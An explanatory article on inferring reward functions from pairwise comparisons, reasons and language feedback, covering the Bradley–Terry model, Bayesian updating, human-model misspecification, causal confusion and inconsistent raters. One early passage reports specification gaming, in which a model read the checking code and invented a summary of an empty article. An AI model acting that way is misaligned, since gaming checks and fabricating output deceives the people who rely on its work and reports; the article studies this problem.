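# Inferring reward functions from comparisons, reasons and natural-language feedback

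## The hidden reward function and the feedback that reveals it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent infers what a person wants from their feedback. The agent can be a robot or a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT. The feedback ranges from a choice between two behaviours, which conveys little, to a remark in the person's own words, which can convey much more. Much of the theory comes from robotics, and companies that build assistants train them with a version of it.

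A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to do or say. Given the current situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. Following a policy produces a behaviour. For a robot, this is a trajectory, the sequence of situations it passes through and actions it takes; for an assistant, it is usually a reply. A *reward function* gives each behaviour a number for how good it is for the person. The agent cannot see this function and has only a learned estimate of it, the *reward model*.

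The simplest reward functions add up *features*, which are describable properties of a behaviour such as "short" or "keeps clear of obstacles". Each feature has a *weight*, the amount of reward that one unit of it adds or removes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes this as

r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

where ξ is the behaviour, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values and w is the list of weights. With weights (3, −1), a behaviour with features (1, 2) earns 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. (For a long trajectory the feature values are sums over time, with later steps counting for less.) Large reward models usually have no such list. A neural network reads the raw text or trajectory and outputs the number directly, but features and weights remain the easiest way to see what it has to learn.

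### Why not write the objective down?

Even specialists have had poor results writing reward functions by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They could work out how nine of these functions would score two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher score.

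The remaining two failed a harder test. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving still scored better at a crash rate about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. A hand-written function can also leave out a feature. If it rewards progress but has no term for the passengers' comfort, jerky acceleration doesn't lower the score.

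Even with the right features, the weights are hard to set. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners the eight features of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and asked them to choose the weights. Five worked without special help. They adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's comparisons of pairs of landings, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are close to 20 points each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the comparisons contained information that these practitioners struggled to express as weights on their own.

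Written task specifications for language models have similar gaps. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of tasks and told them that a loose automatic check would look for an answer to each one in the right basic format. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and made up a summary. Every frontier model they tested exploited its specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings.

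Nobody knows how to write a specification for much of what people want from an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to the fact that people often cannot express their individual preferences. Judging examples is easier. Knox and colleagues note that people are bad at scoring trajectories consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two is better.

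### Training a policy on a reward model

Lambert describes the basic recipe for training language models on human preferences in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. This is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can verify the answer, developers also use that check as a reward, and they use human preferences mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

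The last step needs a brake. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the quantity to maximise as

(1 − λ) · E[r̂(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a reply drawn from the policy π, r̂(y) is the reward model's score for it, and E denotes the average over such replies. π₀ is a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the price of moving. (Many papers call this number β, a letter that has a different job in the theory of feedback below.)

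The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on replies like those it learned from. Without it, the policy can drift into gibberish that scores highly. But the penalty can't fix a reward model that is wrong about ordinary replies. If the reward model credits the wrong feature, training will produce more of that feature. The result therefore depends mostly on how well the feedback identifies the reward function.

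### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to descale a kettle and gets two replies. Reply A is short and has a bulleted list. Reply B runs to several paragraphs and has no list. The user could respond in any of these ways:

- A comparison: "A is better."
- A reason, given along with the comparison: "A is better because it's shorter."
- A critique, which assesses strengths and faults: "A puts the steps in order but never mentions how long to leave the vinegar in. B gives the time, but only in its third paragraph."
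- A free-form comment: "I'm reading this on my phone with one hand."

The comparison takes a second to give but doesn't show what the user liked about A. The comment contains no verdict, but most people would know from it what to change. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) places comparisons, which are easy to give but limited in what they can express, at one end of a spectrum and free language, which is rich but often vague, at the other.

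A teacher has the same options when correcting a pupil. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a learner who writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the answer wrong, supply 35, or point out that the learner forgot to carry. Only the last identifies the faulty step, and it helps only if the learner knows what "carry" means.

Robots also get other feedback, such as demonstrations and presses of a stop button, which is incomplete too. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that a demonstration constrains the reward only along the expert's path, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better.

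### Feedback as a noisy choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed how to treat a mouse click, a sentence and a press of the off switch as the same sort of data. It models each piece of feedback as a choice from the set of things the person could have said or done, and assumes that the person tends to choose well by their own reward function.

The *choice set* C contains the options the person had. In a comparison, these are the two behaviours shown. With an off switch, they are pressing it and leaving it alone. With an instruction, they are all the instructions the person might have given.

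The other is the *grounding function* ψ, which links each option to behaviours of the agent. It is necessary because a reward function scores behaviours, not sentences or button presses. In a comparison, the options are already trajectories, so ψ maps each one to itself. Pressing the off switch stands for whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory that the robot was about to complete. A press therefore amounts to choosing the first of these trajectories over the second. The instruction "Avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely.

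Write R(c) for the average reward, under a reward function r, of the behaviours that ψ attaches to option c. The probability that the person chooses c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The better an option's meaning scores, the more likely the person is to choose it, and poorer options keep some probability. With two behaviours to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption behind reward models for language models.

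The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. For two options whose rewards differ by one unit, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fixing β therefore sets the unit of reward.

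In an appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by starting from a person who settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many probability distributions fit that description. The exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The argument supports the formula as a default when little is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people actually err in this way.

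### Turning a choice into evidence

The formula runs from reward to choice, and the agent needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule reverses it:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′)

P(r) is the probability the agent gave to reward function r before the feedback, and the sum runs over all the candidate reward functions r′. The agent calculates how likely the person's choice was under each candidate. Candidates that made the choice more likely gain probability relative to the others. If two candidates made the choice equally likely, the feedback doesn't change the odds between them.

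Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. With a very high β, the update simply eliminates every reward function on which walking over the rug is good. The robot learns nothing about how much the goal matters, since both paths end there. A demonstration would also have given the robot information about the goal, because the person could have taken a path that never reaches it.

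The sum is easy to compute for a few candidates, but it is usually intractable when the candidates are all the settings of a neural network. Researchers then approximate it or look only for the single reward model that makes the feedback most probable. Baur and colleagues note that the 2020 formalism does not by itself provide a scalable way to learn from several kinds of feedback at once. Their method trains one network to output an approximate distribution over rewards. It uses a separate likelihood formula for each kind of feedback and multiplies the likelihoods to combine the evidence.

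### When the model of the person is wrong

Every update depends on assumptions about the person, including which options they considered (the choice set). *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

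They also simulated the problem in small grid worlds. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it drew badly wrong conclusions. In trials with randomly generated choice sets, the median loss was zero for every type of error, but a few losses were very large. At worst, the robot can update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. This is a concern for language feedback, because nobody can list everything a person might have said.

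Assuming the wrong β also harms reward inference. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β hurts much more than underestimating it. If the assumed β is too high, the agent treats a slip as a considered judgement, and the probability of that slip under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Underestimating β only keeps the agent cautious for longer.

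They recommend fitting β separately for each kind of feedback, by asking people to give feedback on behalf of a reward function that the agent already knows. In their study with seven users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference to comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. In tests with simulated people, fitting β helped when they were short-sighted but hardly at all when they were systematically optimistic.

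*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it proves that the noisy-choice model is robust to any error in β. The difference is probably that the theorem concerns an agent that knows the person's whole policy, whereas Ghosal's agents had five pieces of feedback at a time and had to decide how much to trust each. When the agent knows the whole policy, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change which behaviour is best.

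No model of a person will be exact, so reward inference needs small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Jeon and colleagues are more guarded, warning that with a bad enough model of the person, an agent may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

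### One user, two replies, three hypotheses

The kettle question is small enough to work through by hand with numbers. We can describe each reply by two features. The first is 1 if the reply is short and 0 if it is long. The second is 1 if it has a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't.

| Reply | Short | Bulleted list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

The agent does not know the user's weights. It considers three hypotheses and, before any feedback, finds them equally likely.

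| Hypothesis | Weight on short | Weight on list | Starting probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity matters | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lists matter | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The rationality parameter β is 1, so the agent expects this user to choose the less rewarding option some of the time.

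## Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons

The user says that reply A is better than reply B. If brevity matters to the user, A earns a reward of 2 and B earns 0, so the probability of the user choosing A is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.881. The same is true if lists matter. If neither matters, the probability is 0.5. We then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of these hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of preferring A | After |
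| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity matters | 1/3 | 0.881 | 0.389 |
| Lists matter | 1/3 | 0.881 | 0.389 |
| Neither matters | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.221 |

The agent now has some evidence that the user cares about brevity or lists, but none about which. More choices between the same kinds of reply won't show which it is. If the user chose the short, bulleted reply ten times out of ten, the probability of "neither" would drop to 0.002, and brevity and lists would each be at 0.499. To distinguish them, the agent needs a reason from the user or a comparison between different replies. If the second comparison were instead between a short reply without a list and a long reply with one, and the user chose the short one, brevity would rise to 0.686 and lists would fall to 0.093.

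### From clips to a reward model

When the reward model is a neural network, developers fit the single model that best explains people's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for simulated robots and Atari games. The agents had no access to the true reward and learned only from a reward model, which was continually updated on people's comparisons while the policy trained.

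To choose which pairs to show a person, Christiano and colleagues' system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers so far, predict which clip in each pair the person will prefer. The system then shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

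The person then picks a clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't compare them. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs the person couldn't compare. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

Next comes the likelihood. With two options and β = 1, the noisy-choice formula gives the chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r̂(A)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))]

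where r̂(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of clip A. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r̂(A)) gives the right-hand side, the logistic function of the difference in reward. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Equivalently, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that the person prefers A. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

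Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ(A) · ln P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) · ln P(B ≻ A)]

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. The label μ puts 1 on the clip the person chose and 0 on the other, or ½ on each for a tie. If the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.881, that pair adds 0.127 to the loss. Had the person chosen the other clip, it would have added 2.127. A model that always predicts 50% pays 0.693 per pair. Each training step raises the reward of the chosen clip and lowers that of the other, and it pushes harder the more surprising the choice was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

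In the kettle example, this procedure starts with both weights at zero and raises the weights on "short" and "list" by the same amount. Further increases keep lowering the loss, so the weights would grow forever without a penalty on large values, which Christiano and colleagues include. With the penalty, the fit settles on two equal weights. Unlike the Bayesian agent, the fitted model doesn't represent any uncertainty about whether brevity or lists mattered, and it rewards both. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model rewards a feature that was only correlated with the one that mattered.

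The plain formula also assumes that people hardly ever err when one option is much better, but attention lapses even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Under the plain formula, a slip on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and training will distort the fitted rewards to reduce it. With the 10% allowance, no single slip can add more than 3.

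Finally, the reward model's outputs are rescaled to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so the mean could be set to any value.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

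Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the agent later behaved in ways that the comparisons didn't cover. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played very long rallies.

### The move to language models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. It trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a labeller would judge a summary the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

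Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 heavily overlapping pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. This also took less compute, since the network read each reply only once. They then shifted the scores so that replies written by the labellers averaged zero.

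The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers it had never seen 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so much of the model's error probably comes from their disagreements. A model could in principle exceed 72.6% by predicting the majority view.

### What comparisons can't determine

Adding the same number to the rewards of both options doesn't change the difference between them, so the Bradley–Terry model's predictions stay the same. When the options are an assistant's replies, this number can vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare replies to the same prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about kettles and 1 for a poem therefore doesn't mean the answer is better than the poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen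 pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not reading its raw scores as absolute values.

The missing constant does no harm when the agent only has to pick the best reply to one prompt, but it can do great harm when the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Its best plan is to get there quickly. If every step is worth two points more, the robot gains one point per step, and its best plan is never to arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two reward functions, because the change adds the same total to both clips.

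One remedy is to treat a finished task as continuing forever at zero reward and to include some of those empty steps in the clips, which determines the constant. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though their stated reason was that an ending reveals information about the goal.

Comparisons also give little information about individual steps, because only the total for each clip enters the formula. A three-step clip worth 6 could have earned 2 at every step, or nothing until the last. The model can learn the steps' separate rewards only from clips that combine them differently, or by generalising from similar steps. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, explicitly divide the total among the steps. They first estimate each trajectory's total from the comparisons, then group the steps by their features. Each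 group's reward is the average reward per step of the trajectories it appears in, weighted by the time each trajectory spends in that group. This rule gives a low reward to a harmless step that mostly occurs in bad trajectories, but an earlier study had found it more robust than several more sophisticated alternatives.

Shorter clips would locate the reward more precisely, but Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in very short ones. They also found that the model learned much less per comparison from single frames than from clips. InstructGPT's reward model gave one score to the entire reply.

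When people compare outcomes without error, a Bradley–Terry model can learn only the order of their preferences, because it infers the size of a difference from how often people choose the worse option. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, against a safe option worth 0. Someone who never errs will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9, which makes the gamble a bad one, or 11, which makes it a good one.

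### When preferences don't fit the formula

The Bradley–Terry model strongly constrains preferences. Differences in reward add, so the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. No set of scores can represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition under which the model fits exactly. Suppose that, for a given prompt x, some process draws the winning reply from one distribution, p₊, and the losing reply from another, p₋, and that neither draw affects the other. The chance of seeing y beat y′ is then p₊(y | x) · p₋(y′ | x), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(y′ | x) · p₋(y | x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds, which split into one factor for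 each reply. The score of a reply is therefore

r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

A reply that turns up twice as often among the winners as among the losers scores ln 2, or 0.69.

Developers can meet this condition by using one system to write good replies and a separate one to write bad ones, but making each winner by editing the loser breaks it. Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation as a warning sign rather than proof of a bad fit. Preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry model could always have come from independent draws, even if the actual data did not.

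If the preferences don't fit, training still converges on something definite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's true preferences and the model's predictions. For a pair in which people choose A with probability p and the model predicts q, this divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

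It is zero when the prediction q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model that comes closest to people's preferences on the pairs they saw.

Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the closest model gives the replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The divergence is 0.193 per pair, and more data will not reduce it. If almost all the comparisons are between A and B, the model gets that pair right but does even worse on the other two.

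Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of synthetic preferences, one that fits the formula and one that they distorted so that it doesn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target on both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the set that fits, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the distorted one.

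### How much data is enough

Two properties of the data determine how quickly the model learns to rank replies correctly. One is the *margin*, the difference between the true scores of two replies. When the margin is large, a moderate error in the estimated scores won't reverse the order of the replies. In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order. The model then learned the order much better from small samples, and most of the gain came on pairs whose scores had been close together.

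The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the compared pairs pin down the scores of the replies that the model will later have to judge. To calculate it, take two candidate reward models f and g and find

(average squared disagreement about the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test replies)

The connectivity is the lowest value any two candidates can produce. Low connectivity means two reward models can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about new replies.

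The kettle data are an extreme case. The numerator is zero because "brevity matters" and "lists matter" make identical predictions about A and B, while the denominator is positive because their predictions differ for a short reply without a list. Connectivity is therefore zero, however many times the question is repeated. The same thing happens if the model has a separate score for each item and labellers compare recipes only with recipes and poems only with poems. The model then can't place the two groups on one scale.

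Pukdee and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated margins is at most proportional to a complexity term divided by the connectivity. The complexity term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so in the worst case, halving the connectivity can require four times as much data, and halving the margin can require sixteen times as much. In their simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

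They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than the first two datasets, which concentrate on safety and are less informative about the general requests in the test. The theory predicts this result, but four datasets is a small sample, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test data resembled its own. A separate reward model, not people, supplied the test labels. The margins in the table also come from the learned models, since nobody can observe the true margins.

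### Do people judge by summed reward or by regret?

Christiano's formula assumes that people judge each clip by adding up the reward within it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

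They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in σ + V*(end)]

where V* is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. The chance of preferring A is then the logistic function of B's regret minus A's. Take the robot that loses a point per step, five steps from its goal. After two steps towards the goal it has lost 2 and will lose 3 more, so its regret is 5 − 5 = 0. After two steps away it has also lost 2, but it still has seven to go, so its regret is 9 − 5 = 4. Summed reward rates the two clips equal.

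To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game, with the rewards given as sums of money. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the two models assigned people's actual choices a geometric average probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

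The difference mattered more for what the agent learned. With 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always succeeded. These results included extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected only to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model led to worse driving than acting at random.

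The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful when they know little about the task. Regret is also much harder to compute, since V* changes every time the reward model does. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that partly accounts for what happens after the clip without making all the assumptions of the regret model.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on summed reward work so well even if people judge by regret. A model fitted on the assumption that people compare summed reward learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. Used as a reward, this quantity still favours the right actions, and it even speeds up learning because every mistake is penalised immediately. The added constant is again a problem,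 because if the best action scores slightly above zero instead of exactly zero, the agent may go round in circles to collect the surplus and never finish the task.

The two models make the same predictions when an assistant gives a single reply to a single prompt, but different predictions in long conversations and tasks with many steps, where a comparison may cover only part of the work.

Developers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and asked some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved answers slightly towards summed reward. The second moved them towards regret, but by too little to rule out chance with nine people per group. Teaching people to calculate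 one quantity or the other had a much stronger effect, but it didn't always improve the resulting reward functions. People taught to use summed reward followed that model more closely than an untrained group, but their answers produced worse reward functions.

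## How comparison data misleads a reward model

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly, and a policy trained with it can still learn to do the wrong thing. The model may infer the wrong reward from the choices, the choices themselves may be flawed, or developers may optimize the policy too strongly against the reward model.

### Crediting the wrong feature

In the kettle question, the fitted model rewarded both brevity and lists, a small case of causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how much damage such confusion can do even when labels are plentiful and free of error. They used simulated robot tasks with a known reward function and had a program label 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to it. They then fitted a reward model to the labels and compared a policy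 trained on that model with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned the signed difference in position instead. For example, spoons 5 cm and 1 cm in front of the mouth are at positions +5 and +1, and they get rewards of −5 and −1 whether the reward is minus the distance or minus the position. But when the spoon is behind the head, at −10, the distance-based reward is −10 and the position-based reward is +10. The policy trained on the learned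 reward therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

This couldn't show up in the accuracy figures because the test pairs came from the same mix of skilled and clumsy trajectories as the training pairs. Accuracy measures how well the reward model ranks behaviour like that in the training pairs, but policy training then favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it is unlike anything in those pairs. In one of Tien's comparisons, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

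A better check is to use the learned reward to score behaviour known to be good. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and −27 under the true one, while the successful policy scored 124 and 129. Because the learned reward ranks the worse policy higher, the failure can't be explained by the reinforcement-learning algorithm not finding the good behaviour. Tien and colleagues also calculated how the learned reward responds to small changes in each input. For feeding, that response should reverse direction as the spoon passes the mouth, but it didn't.

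Labeling errors and missing information made the problem worse. When the reward model had no data on where the food was, the feeding success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

No remedy worked in every task. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading input was a relevant one. Performance on the scratching task improved sharply once the reward model received a ready-made signal for "scratched". A penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. In a test that Tien describes as preliminary, fifty rounds of fresh comparisons on the latest policy's behaviour didn't fix the problem either, although Christiano and colleagues had found such comparisons essential.

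The most direct remedy is a comparison that separates the suspect features, as in the kettle example. But someone has to suspect the right features first, and a person's stated reason can point to them.

An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay to the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

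### Answers without a settled preference

Fitting a reward model assumes that the person had a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It places answers on a spectrum, with *non-attitudes* at one end, where people have no opinion but must choose an answer anyway. In the middle are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. At the other end are genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and across wordings. Some answers are also wrong because of measurement errors, for example when a rater misreads the task.

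The evidence comes from ratings rather than comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

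Their other dataset is PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Details in Ghafouri's appendix suggest that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for fewer than the claimed 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and counted how many majority verdicts changed when the panels came from only part of the pool. Using the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. Together that is 28, or just under 19%, so the headline figure probably combines the two counts. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts,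 whose verdicts flip easily, so ordinary data would probably show fewer flips.

The filtered verdicts are not clearly better, either. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across a random selection of that person's ratings. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

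Filters that look for disagreement with other raters have a worse record. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who click through without doing the task. Beyond the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, the methods became less accurate at separating spammers from honest raters, and they often removed honest people with minority views. The methods work best on spammers who answer at random, but most real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on such evidence and looking at other signals, such as time spent and questions with known answers.

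*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method intended to separate spam from systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, the method recovered the correct labels for a minority group that had a quarter as much data as the majority, but its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from 0% to 25%.

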